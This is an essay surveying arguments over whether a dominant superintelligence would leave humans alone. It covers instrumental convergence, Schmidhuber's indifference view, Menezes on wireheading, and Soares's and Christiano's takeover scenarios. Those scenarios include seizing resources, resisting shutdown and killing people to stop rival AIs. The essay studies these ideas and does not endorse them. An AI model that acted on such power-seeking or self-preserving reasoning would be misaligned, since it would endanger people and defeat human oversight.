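# Would a Dominant Superintelligence Leave Humans Alone?

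## What the arrangement is and what could hold it in place

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought and planning. Nobody has built one, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued for about two decades over how it would treat people. Much of the argument concerns machines that serve humanity or destroy it. An intermediate case is an AI that could stop anyone from doing anything but has no particular interest in people and intervenes only occasionally, leaving humans to otherwise run their own affairs. The questions are whether that arrangement could last, what would hold it in place, and what would turn it into control or harm. Nothing like it has happened, so the evidence is mostly argument, simple models and analogy, with a little from the behaviour of existing AI systems.

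### Four features

The arrangement combines a dominant AI, enforcement power, disinterest in humans, and occasional intervention.

A dominant AI is a superintelligence, or a group acting as one, that no human body or other AI can overrule or resist. The idea of a single dominant power is older than the current worry about AI. Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) gave the name "singleton" to a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, but a government of the whole Earth would not if independent space colonies lay within reach. Agents who all came to hold the same values could also form a singleton, so a group of AIs can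 count as a dominant AI.

Enforcement power is the ability to detect and stop what one wants stopped, whoever objects. Both halves matter. An army that could flatten any laboratory on Earth, but could not find the one it was looking for, would not have it. Having the power is also a separate matter from using it. Bostrom imagines a machine singleton that people would hardly notice from day to day, because it enforces a few background conditions and leaves the rest alone, and he warns against assuming that it would share the habit of large human bureaucracies of micromanaging and expanding their own powers. (Some philosophers would still object to living under it, since they count exposure to a power that could interfere at will as domination, even if the power never acts.)

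Disinterest here means having no goals about humans, for or against. This differs from the word's older sense of impartiality, since an impartial judge still wants each party to get what is due. Hostility is a goal about humans, that they suffer or die, so a disinterested AI would not be hostile. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a review of the debate for policymakers, found that serious accounts of AI danger almost uniformly dismiss the malevolent machine as a film plot and locate the danger in indifference. He points out that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they wish to enslave the species. Benevolence also involves goals about humans, and it could well lead to more interference than disinterest would. Eden's example is an AI that means well, misunderstands what people value, and puts everyone on hallucinogenic drugs.

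An AI with no goals about humans might still study them closely if they could get in its way or if it had a use for something they own, just as a driver with no feelings about deer still brakes for one in the road.

The last feature, occasional intervention, depends on this too. If the AI has no goals about people, each intervention has to serve something else it wants. It might stop a group of engineers from building another AI powerful enough to threaten it, yet let a war between two countries go on because neither side's missiles come near its equipment. A disinterested AI has no reason to prevent the war, though people who picture an aloof guardian tend to assume that it would.

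### A scale of outcomes

What happens to people under a dominant AI can be placed on a scale of five steps.

1. *Left alone.* People farm, trade, vote and quarrel as before. The AI's factories run somewhere in the asteroid belt, and decades pass without a word from it.
2. *Policed on a few matters.* The AI enforces a short list of prohibitions. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence), the example is a Russian plan to invade Poland: the AI tells Russia that the attack will fail and, if Russia goes ahead regardless, destroys the weapons without injuring anyone. Ordinary murders remain a matter for the police.
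3. *Managed or taxed.* The AI takes a third of every country's electricity for its own computing and decides how many power stations each may build. People keep their homes and most of their habits, but they plan their economies around its demands.
4. *Displaced from land and resources.* Solar fields and data centres spread over the plains, and the inhabitants have to go. This need not mean misery for the survivors. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a humanity that lives as well as its small allotment of matter and energy permits, has no control over anything larger, and never gets more.
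5. *Killed.* The sea mink is Eden's example. Hunters wiped it out, though nobody had set out to exterminate the species. Humans could go the same way if the AI's industry made the planet unlivable and the AI had no reason to mind.

The steps rank how much the AI interferes with people, which is not quite the same as how badly people fare. For example, the citizens of a country about to be overrun would rather live under the second step than the first. Dominance alone does not determine which step applies. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a reference entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, allows for both a singleton that tolerates diverse societies within its domain and one that obliterates the civilisation when it comes to power.

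### Why the question starts where correction ends

While humans can still punish or correct an AI, it may behave well only to avoid the consequences of behaving badly. Its developers can retrain it or switch it off, courts can fine the company, and customers can leave. Under those conditions, a system with good goals can look the same from outside as one that has bad goals and understands its situation.

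Dominance removes all of that at once. Bostrom lists the processes that limit the damage when an ordinary state goes bad: competitors overtake it, neighbours intervene, its people emigrate, foreign technology comes in, and the sight of better-run societies encourages reformers. A singleton has no competitors or neighbours, so none of these processes would limit the damage if it went bad. He also thinks that a singleton, once formed, might be permanently stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. But stable rule doesn't guarantee that the ruler will keep behaving as it did at the start.

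Restraint here means leaving people their lives, resources and choices when the AI could take them. It would have to come from the AI's side. The AI's goals could produce it, if they include human survival or if humans don't stand in their way. The AI's interests could also produce it, if people are worth more to the AI intact than ruined. Or it could come from design, if the builders limited what the AI may do before it became too powerful to limit.

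These sources of restraint overlap, because a limit that builders install works only if the finished system follows it, but they would fail in different ways. Restraint based on interests lasts as long as it serves those interests. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) warned that an agent that cooperates with humans because cooperation serves its goals would turn on them as soon as it expected to do better by destroying them, even though its goals had not changed. Restraint by design can fail because of anything the builders forgot to specify or failed to build into the system.

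### Intelligence and goals can vary independently

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, stated in the same paper, implies that a sufficiently intelligent being would not necessarily see the value of other minds and act accordingly. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A superintelligence could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

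Bostrom accepts that a very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and that a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay clever for long. He also allows that there may be moral truths, and even that they might motivate any fully rational being, but he argues that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty those truths appeal to. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and as physically possible machines.

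The thesis shows only that a disinterested superintelligence and a devoted one are both possible. It assigns no probability to either, but Bostrom suggests other ways to predict a superintelligence's goals. Competent designers may get the goals they aimed for, and a mind copied from a human brain may keep human motives. He also thinks a machine that values only the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

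### Most goals call for the same means

Bostrom's remaining way to predict an AI's behaviour doesn't require knowing its final goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and argued that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom credits Omohundro with the idea and developed it into what he named the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

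The pi machine illustrates reasoning that doesn't depend on its particular goal. More computers yield more decimals, and computers take matter and energy, so the machine has a reason to acquire both. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or giving it another goal, because it would then stop calculating. People who might do either are obstacles, and so is a rival system.

A modest goal may not stop an AI from gathering resources. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count, and then to verify the check. Each round adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent continues if it loses nothing by using the resources and has no better use for them. He grants that the reasoning is weaker for an agent that has no easy way to gather resources or that faces competitors of similar strength.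 A dominant AI has no such competitors and could probably find easy ways to gather resources.

How far instrumental convergence holds is disputed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three increasingly strong claims that its defenders often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently and catastrophically disempowering humanity. Thorstad observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The example applies only partly to a disinterested AI, which by definition lacks concern for human welfare, though its builders might have given it a rule that restrains it in the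 same way.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that an agent usually does best to stay switched on. They modelled an agent in a small world of connected states, each with its own reward, and asked what its best course would be if the rewards were reshuffled among the states. In their example, the agent can enter one of two rooms, each with several states to move between, or shut down for good. Shutdown is a single state, so under most reshufflings one of the rooms contains a better reward, and the agent does best to stay on. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so counting reshuffled versions reveals little about what it will do. He then replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless inner states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can count sheep forever and never leave. By the same counting, most agents should now choose Dreamland.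 A defender can answer that a sensible agent would see that all those states are much alike, but would then be giving up the counting on which the original result depends.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic and finds a grain of truth in the thesis. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, and asks what an agent with randomly chosen goals would prefer. Often there is no answer, because some forms of power can't be ranked without knowing the agent's goals. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have a choice between two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid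 one particular outcome should take the first option, because the second leaves a one-in-six chance of that outcome. But if the agent only wants to achieve one particular outcome, it should take the second, which gives it a one-half chance instead of one third.

The difficulty lessens as the power an agent could gain approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any agent that maximises its expected success, absolute power is at least as good as any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose prospects are already excellent without such power, or one with a built-in aversion to seeking power.

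A dominant AI is already near the top, so the result applies mainly to keeping the power it has. That alone would give it a reason to block rival systems and attempts to shut it down, which amounts to policing a few matters. Tarsney leaves open whether it would go further, since one agent's power does not always come at another's expense. For example, in a group of friends so deferential that any of them could dictate the pizza toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and will not give way, power is at least partly competitive.

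### Five views

There are five positions on what a dominant AI would do with humans. The first is that a mind so far above ours would take no more notice of people than people take of ants. The second is that complete indifference would be deadly, because an AI that gives human lives no weight will sooner or later want what people need to survive. The third is that slight care would be enough, meaning a real preference for human survival that is very weak beside the AI's other goals. The fourth, held by some economists, is that the AI's self-interest would restrain it. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses a simple model to argue that even an acquisitive superintelligence would stop short of taking everything under "surprisingly weak conditions". People who hold the fifth position don't rely on any of these and want the restraint built in beforehand, for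 instance by making the dominant AI a night-watchman, whose only task is to prevent large-scale violence, catastrophe and challenges to its own role.

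## The view that a superior mind would ignore humans

The best-known defender of this view is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who helped invent long short-term memory, a neural network that companies later used for speech recognition and translation. He has predicted for decades that AIs will become much smarter than people. He thinks people have little to fear from this because he expects the machines to be more interested in other things, not because he expects them to be kind.

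### Schmidhuber's case

Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consulting firm BCG, that most beings are mainly interested in those similar to themselves, because they can work or compete with them. He expected superintelligent AIs to be mainly interested in other superintelligent AIs, just as politicians are interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs. He told The Hindu, in *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), that the beings to fear are those who share your goals and have to fight you for them, which is why man's worst enemy is another man. He also argues that AIs would have no use for human bodies. He calls the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines live off the energy of human brains, the stupidest ever, because a brain produces about thirty watts and keeping its owner alive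 takes much more.

Schmidhuber told Tian (2024), in *Jürgen Schmidhuber: The Father of Generative AI Without Turing Award*, that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, and that space is hostile to humans but suits properly designed robots. He expects societies of machines that mine their own raw materials, repair themselves and copy themselves. Companies would be under heavy pressure to create them because the machines would make their owners very rich. The machines would then spread to the asteroid belt and other planets, and almost all AIs would soon be far from Earth.

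Another argument for this view is that people are much smarter than ants and have not killed them off. Schmidhuber told BCG that all ants together still weigh about as much as all humans, though he gave no source for the figure.

This argument has the advantage that it doesn't require the AI to be benevolent or its builders to have been skilful. But its claim that minds take more interest in those similar to them generalises from animals that evolved among their own kind, and a machine built for some purpose might not share this tendency. Even if it did, it could still greatly affect humans, just as a farmer probably thinks more about his neighbours than about his wheat but still harvests the wheat.

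The claim about shared goals has a similar gap. Locusts and farmers have hardly any goals in common, but they want the same crop. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments about resources suggest that an AI could compete with people in the same way, since very different goals require matter and energy. Schmidhuber has to answer that far more of both is available beyond Earth, so his view depends mostly on the argument about space.

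### What happens when the fascination ends

Schmidhuber predicted in a 2018 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Juergen Schmidhuber*) that AIs would at first be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, and would want to understand both completely. Once they did, they would lose interest, as anybody does in things they understand. He called the result "protection through lack of interest". According to a summary on the podcast site VoiceRank, he has also claimed that AI scientists would be motivated to protect life.

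On this view, curiosity protects people at first and boredom protects them later, but either could fail. A biologist fascinated by a rare frog may guard its pond or dissect the frog. An AI that wanted to understand civilisation completely might want to know what a city does when the food stops arriving, and cutting off the food would be a faster way to find out than waiting and watching. Once the AI has learned what it wanted to know, curiosity no longer gives it a reason to keep anyone alive. People are then safe only if the AI has moved away or has no use for anything they depend on.

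Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most prominent writers on the danger of extinction from AI, argue directly against the curiosity stage in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As they describe it, Schmidhuber noticed that science and art both involve simplicity. Scientists look for simple explanations, and people find symmetrical faces beautiful, perhaps because one half predicts the other. He proposed giving AIs a single overriding goal, to find simple explanations for everything they observe. He thought such an AI would want to keep humans around because they make science and art.

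Yudkowsky and Soares agree that paying humans to do science is one way to get simple explanations, but they argue that an AI could get far more of them by building huge numbers of devices. Each device would produce complicated-looking data from a simple seed, such as the starting number of a random-number generator, and then reveal the seed, which gives the data a very short explanation. The AI could do this thousands or millions of times for each explanation it would get from talking to people. Yudkowsky raised this objection with Schmidhuber in person after a talk in 2009.

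A defender could argue that the AI would soon understand its own devices and find them dull. That might be right, and a goal that rewarded only deep discoveries would be harder to satisfy with a trick. But humans would also have to keep offering deep discoveries, and Schmidhuber himself expects AIs to eventually understand them fully.

The supplement illustrates the mistake with an experiment on beetles. In the late 1970s the biologist Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. Some beetles came to lay fewer eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some cannibalised larvae, though one might have hoped they would just eat less. Natural selection doesn't plan, so this is only an analogy for an AI, but it illustrates how a search for anything that meets a target can produce a result that nobody pictured when they chose the target.

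Even an AI that stayed fascinated by humans might not keep them alive. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that valued its history could store human brains, or a digital record of them, and not need living people. They think it much more likely that the AI would find other minds more interesting than ours and use our matter and energy to build them.

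### How far the ant comparison goes

The survival of ants is weaker evidence than it looks. People destroy ant nests whenever they dig foundations or lay a road, and they rarely check first. In Politico Magazine's *When Sam Altman Predicts a 'Superintelligence' Might Arrive* (2025), the interviewer credited this point to Yudkowsky and put it to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman said he didn't think AI would treat humans like ants, because people get to align it with human values. His answer rests on a hope about how AI will be designed, so it doesn't support the idea that a superior mind would leave humans alone of its own accord.

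Ants as a group have survived alongside humans because they are small and extremely numerous, breed fast and can live almost anywhere. A family can poison the ants in its kitchen every summer and have ants again the next year. Humans need farmland, fresh water and a fairly narrow range of temperatures, and they take about two decades to grow up. They might be more like a large animal that needs a particular habitat. In an interview with The Hindu, Schmidhuber conceded that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they never knew about, but he answered "No" when asked whether people could go the way of the Neanderthals.

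The comparison with ants is also incomplete because ants can't build anything that threatens us. If they could, we would watch them closely. People who have built one superintelligence could presumably build another, so even a dominant AI with no feelings about them would want to know what their laboratories were doing.

It is also hard to say what it would mean to leave ants unharmed. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, doing what the ants want as the ants' own concepts define it. He tells the story in seven short "memoirs" by these humans, and in every version something goes wrong or gets lost.

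In the first, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, but never take up science, so they are helpless when a disease kills the ants. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals next to ant colonies to have something to spear. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, because they can't understand what an anteater farm is.

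Tighter rules cause other problems. Humans who may only pass on information can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain infection to them. Humans who may act only in ways the ants would recognise steer infected ants away from the colony, but can't use an antifungal. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that the ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light and watch other colonies develop faster.

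The sixth memoir comes nearest to leaving the ants alone. In it, the anthill is sacred and nobody may alter it, while human laboratories spread over Mars and beyond to guard it against meteorites and new diseases. Conitzer allows that some readers might accept this, but he objects that the ants might also have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different anthills, which the rule permanently prevents.

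The memoirs don't apply directly, because serving someone is harder than leaving them alone. But an AI that wanted to do no harm would still need to know what harms people, and people could warn it only about things they have concepts for. The humans in the memoirs at least care about getting it right, whereas an AI indifferent to people wouldn't set up a council.

Unlike ants, humans can describe what is happening to them and complain. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligence would be only somewhat beyond us, so that people could still weigh in on its decisions with effort and help. He doubts it, and points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century.

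### An AI that loses interest in everything

A superintelligence might also leave humans alone because it stops caring about anything. Menezes (2016) argues in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that any superintelligence with a designed goal will end up inert.

Menezes assumes that an intelligent system acts to maximise a utility function, a rule that gives each state of the world a score. Engineers write this rule, but either the rule or the system's means of consulting it has to be part of the system's own program, so the system could tamper with it. The engineers can add protections, though a superintelligence can, by definition, find ways around them that no human thought of, including persuading a human to help. He concludes that tampering will eventually happen.

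Menezes illustrates what happens next with a sliding-block puzzle that has eight numbered tiles in a grid of nine cells. The system scores 100 − n if the tiles are in order after n steps, and −n if they are not. In his example, the shortest solution takes two moves and so scores 98. He then gives the system the option of replacing the scoring rule with one that awards infinity for any arrangement of the tiles. No solution can score higher, so the system replaces the rule and does nothing more, without moving a tile. Menezes thinks the same holds for every designed superintelligence, whatever its task.

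The weak step in Menezes's argument is the system's choice to rewrite its rule. Menezes compares 98 under the old rule with infinity under the new one, but the system has only the old rule when it chooses. Suppose that rewriting takes one step and the system then stops. The tiles are still out of order, so the outcome scores −1 under the old rule, far worse than solving the puzzle. A parent offered a pill that would make her blissfully happy and indifferent to her children would probably refuse it for the same reason. Omohundro expected AIs to protect their goals from modification, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* also lists goal preservation among the things AIs would value as a means to their ends.

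Menezes's argument is stronger for an AI that wants the score itself, however it is produced. That AI would tamper. But if it wants a high score for as long as possible, it has to keep its hardware running, and somebody might repair the fault or switch it off. It would have reason to secure a power supply and keep people away from the machine. Only an AI whose new rule gave the same score even after it was switched off would have no reason to defend itself.

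Menezes makes an exception for evolved systems. Selection eliminates those that fail to persist, so an evolved superintelligence would put its own survival first and be dangerous to humans. A designed superintelligence could also start an evolutionary process before rewriting its goals. The harder its goals are to rewrite, the more time there is for this to happen, so he concludes that protecting the goals better makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous.

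The exception may be larger than he allows. A company whose expensive AI became inactive would scrap it and try another design, and enough rounds of this would select for AIs that stay active. Schmidhuber expects competition to have a similar effect. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an older email interview, he wrote that people will give AIs many conflicting goals and that physical resources will help determine which of those goals survive. This is hard to reconcile with his reassurances. He pictures trillions of different AIs competing, and only a few would need to have a use for the Earth for humans not to be left alone, even if all the others had left for the asteroids.

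### When the view would be right

An AI could ignore humans if it got what it wanted without touching what they need. Any industry it built on Earth would have to stay small or move off the planet before its side effects became deadly. The AI would also have to satisfy its curiosity by watching and reading, without experimenting on people.

For a superintelligence to ignore people, they would also have to be harmless to it. They might be, if it were so far ahead that nothing they built could catch up. Otherwise it would need to monitor chip factories and large computers and occasionally intervene, which isn't quite ignoring people and belongs to the second step on the scale of outcomes.

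Humans would be left alone only if other AIs stayed away too. A single dominant AI might be better for people in this respect than Schmidhuber's trillions of AIs, because it would have its own reasons to stop a rival from gathering resources on Earth. People might benefit from this even if the dominant AI didn't care whether they did.

Inertness would protect people only if every superintelligence they built became inert before doing serious damage. An inert AI couldn't stop anyone from building another.

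## The view that complete indifference is deadly

Schmidhuber expects AIs to leave Earth because space has far more energy and raw material. But Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no concern for people would destroy them, however much it could take elsewhere. He quotes Yudkowsky's older line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

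### From indifference to death

Soares's argument is easiest to examine as a chain of steps.

1. The AI has goals that it could achieve better with more matter and energy.
2. It gives no weight to whether people live or die.
3. It therefore takes any resource that is worth more to it than the cost of taking it.
4. Sunlight, land and living matter are worth more to a dominant AI than they cost to take, because nobody can resist.
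5. The AI takes them, and people die.

Instrumental convergence supports the claim that more resources would help an AI. Soares argues that an AI can take resources from both space and the biosphere, so the abundance of space doesn't give it a reason to leave the biosphere alone. Someone clearing out an abandoned house who finds ten thousand pounds in the safe will still pick up the twenty-pound note on the kitchen table. People who expect an AI to mine asteroids instead tend to compare the energy in the biosphere with the energy in the Sun, but for Soares the relevant comparison is with the energy the harvest would use up.

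The AI would start on Earth, because its first machines are already there. While it had few machines, it would have a reason to send them to the richest site, such as Mercury, and leave other places alone, since machines used on Earth couldn't also be used on Mercury. But that reason would soon disappear if the machines could copy themselves.

An AI would gain very little energy by burning the biosphere. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. Even if that held for the whole planet, all life on Earth would contain only as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a millisecond. Soares thinks the AI might burn it anyway to get a faster start, since cosmic expansion is carrying galaxies out of its reach.

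### A gap in the shell

In *The Sun is big*, Yudkowsky (2024) applies the same reasoning to sunlight. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Earth would then freeze unless the AI left a gap for sunlight to reach it.

The gap would cost the AI very little. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance *d* from the Sun to Earth, it has spread over an imaginary sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, intercepts a disc of that light with area π*R*². The fraction that reaches Earth is therefore

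π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)².

Earth has a radius of about 6,370 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts roughly one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light.

Yudkowsky compares a request for this gap with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion, which is the same fraction. He expects Arnault to say no. The comparison addresses only the claim, popular among people who want AI development to speed up, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is big. Yudkowsky grants that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but the purchase would then be explained almost entirely by his wanting the cookie and very little by his wealth. Even if Arnault spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are many more possible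 purchases than that.

This shows that needing few resources is not a reason to do something, but not that rich agents refuse small requests. Arnault is also an awkward example because, as readers of the essay pointed out, he has given about $100 million to charity. They also objected that he can't give everyone $77, which would cost over $600 billion, while an AI would have only one Earth to spare. And people would be asking to keep something they already have, which is a more sympathetic request than asking for a gift. Another reader answered that humans might not be the only ones asking, because many generations of earlier AIs could claim a planet too.

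These objections matter if the AI is at all like Arnault, who presumably cares about some other people. If it cares about nobody, they don't help. (Yudkowsky also denies that people could pay for the sunlight by trading with the AI, which depends on what their labour would be worth to it.)

He adds that an AI that did care wouldn't need a large Solar System to keep humans alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everybody alive, and Earth receives about 200,000 times as much from the Sun. Growing food takes much more energy, because crops waste most of the light that falls on them, but there would still be plenty to spare.

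### Harm as a by-product

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in a comment on Soares's post that the by-products of rapid industrial growth on Earth were a much more important and more believable danger than a shell around the Sun. Even an AI that wanted nothing belonging to people would kill them if it built a great deal on Earth without caring what that did to the climate.

Heat would be enough to cause this, even if the AI's power stations emitted no carbon dioxide, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) models what happens to a planet like Earth when energy use keeps growing. People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours in 2022, an average of about 20 terawatts. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre, and Earth reflects about 30% of it and absorbs the rest, about 121,000 terawatts. Human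 waste heat is about one part in 6,000 of that, and for now its effect on the climate is negligible beside that of greenhouse gases. It would have to grow about sixtyfold, or just under six doublings, to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight, and would equal absorbed sunlight after twelve and a half doublings.

A warmer planet radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero. If waste heat is a fraction *r* of absorbed sunlight, the surface therefore warms by

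Δ*T* = *T*₀ [(1 + *r*)^¼ − 1],

where *T*₀ is the present average of about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. Applied to successive doublings, the formula gives these results:

| Doublings of energy use | Power (terawatts) | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1,300 | 1.1% | 0.8 °C |
| 9 | 10,500 | 9% | 6 °C |
| 10 | 21,000 | 17% | 12 °C |
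| 12 | 84,000 | 69% | 41 °C |
| 13 | 168,000 | 139% | 70 °C |

The early doublings do little harm, but only three doublings separate a warming of less than one degree from one of six. Balbi and Lingam cite work suggesting that a rapid warming of six degrees might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At about twelve degrees, heat stress could make large regions uninhabitable for humans and other placental mammals. At around 42 degrees, the planet could begin to lose its water.

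The model is crude and leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, so Balbi and Lingam think it probably understates the warming. When they tested it on the heat that industrial regions might release by 2100, it gave 0.36 degrees of warming, while detailed climate simulations had given between 0.44 and 0.54.

A more serious qualification is that the amount of heating depends on the energy source. The table applies to fuels such as uranium or hydrogen, or to sunlight brought in from space, all of which add heat that Earth would not otherwise have had. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway. They add heat only because they are darker than what they cover, and by Balbi and Lingam's formula the added heat is at most about 30% of the power they produce.

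But solar panels take up land, so people might escape the heat and still lose their farms. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a study of how fast robots could build more robots, estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run a hundred trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each. That is 10,000 terawatts, about what the world would use if present energy use doubled nine times. Panels that turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover at least a fifth of the Earth's surface to supply it, and less than a third of that surface is land.

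### How soon, and at what cost to the AI

At 2% growth a year, roughly the average since the industrial revolution began, nine doublings would take a little over 300 years. An AI with self-copying factories could complete them much faster. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that once robots can do all physical work, the number of robots might at first double in about a year, and eventually in days or weeks. The first figure comes partly from comparing the value of American factories with what those factories produce in a year, and the second from an analogy with rats and fruit flies. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview from the organisation where Davidson and Hadshar did their study, also gives a figure of roughly one doubling a year.

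If total energy use doubled every year from today's level, the world would be six degrees warmer in nine years. The warming would probably take somewhat longer, because robots are still a small part of the economy and could multiply many times before they used most of its energy.

An AI might stop before then for its own sake, since hot surroundings make machines harder to cool. But electronics can work at temperatures that would kill a person, so overheating might become a problem for the AI long after it became fatal to humans. The AI would also have good reasons to move its industry into space eventually, though perhaps not before the planet became unlivable.

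Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He estimated that by killing everyone it could gain extra resources worth between a billionth and a trillionth of the total. This is plausible if delay matters mainly because galaxies slip out of reach, since that happens over billions of years, and a month is about a hundred-billionth of ten billion years. Soares's argument holds even if the gain is that small, because an AI that gives human lives no weight at all would kill everyone for a trillionth more.

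A few days could matter much more in a war between AIs, because the side that grows faster could end up with a far larger share of everything. Christiano thought such a war was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, and he put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He considered it less likely that an AI would kill people incidentally because it cared only about resources. A dominant AI has no equals to compete with, so the danger of war comes mostly before it becomes dominant.

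Killing billions is also different from killing everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that extinction needs its own explanation, because people live in many different places and some might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Waste heat partly provides one, since it would warm the whole planet. But people might still survive near the poles at twelve degrees of warming, so an AI that stopped there could drive humanity from most of its land without wiping it out. At forty degrees, it is much harder to imagine people surviving without the AI's help.

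### People could build another one

Soares gives another reason, unrelated to energy, to expect a superintelligence to kill people. People who had built one superintelligence might build a rival, and he thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart than to protect everything it owned from whatever they built next.

This motive applies even to an AI with small ambitions. An AI whose only goal was to keep one laboratory running would still lose everything if a rival system took the building. The motive would remain even if energy were free.

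But the AI only needs people not to build superintelligences, and it could stop them without killing them. It could destroy every chip factory and large computer, which would set people back by years, and do it again once they had rebuilt. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could have almost no chance of serious trouble from humans while using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Soares, however, expects killing people to be much easier than monitoring those who are trying to hide.

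A dominant AI could already detect and stop humans who threatened it, so it would be comparing the effort of doing that indefinitely with the effort of killing everyone once, and nobody has good estimates of either. Complete indifference makes the comparison dangerous because the AI wouldn't count the deaths themselves as a reason against killing. Killing would be more attractive to an AI that was still gaining power and couldn't yet rely on its surveillance.

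### Goals that leave room for people

Soares's argument fails if extra resources are of no use to the AI, or if taking them would set back its own goals. An AI that wants only a proof of one particular theorem may have no reason to build anything more once it has the proof. An AI that cares only about what happens inside one crater on the Moon might have no use for land on Earth. An AI whose goals penalize side effects would set itself back by warming the oceans. None of these goals is about humans, so an AI indifferent to humans could have any of them and leave people alone.

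Yudkowsky and Soares think such goals are unlikely to last. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the supplement to their book, they compare the AI with a scuba diver. A diver who runs short of air will fight to reach the surface, but doesn't keep a growing pile of oxygen canisters at home. The diver may also want to make the world better, though, and because that desire has no natural limit, any resources not needed for air can go towards it. An AI with many goals would therefore want all the resources it could get if even one of its goals were unlimited. A limited goal might have the same effect if the AI could never be quite sure of having achieved it, as with Bostrom's 32 paperclips, or if the goal were to defend something against distant aliens until the end of time.

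Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big* that a goal covering everything an AI knows about is simpler than one with extra parts that limit it in space, time and effort. He thinks that if training left an AI with a hundred separate goals, at least one would probably lack such limits. If each of the hundred had a 5% chance of being unlimited, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was unlimited would be over 99%.

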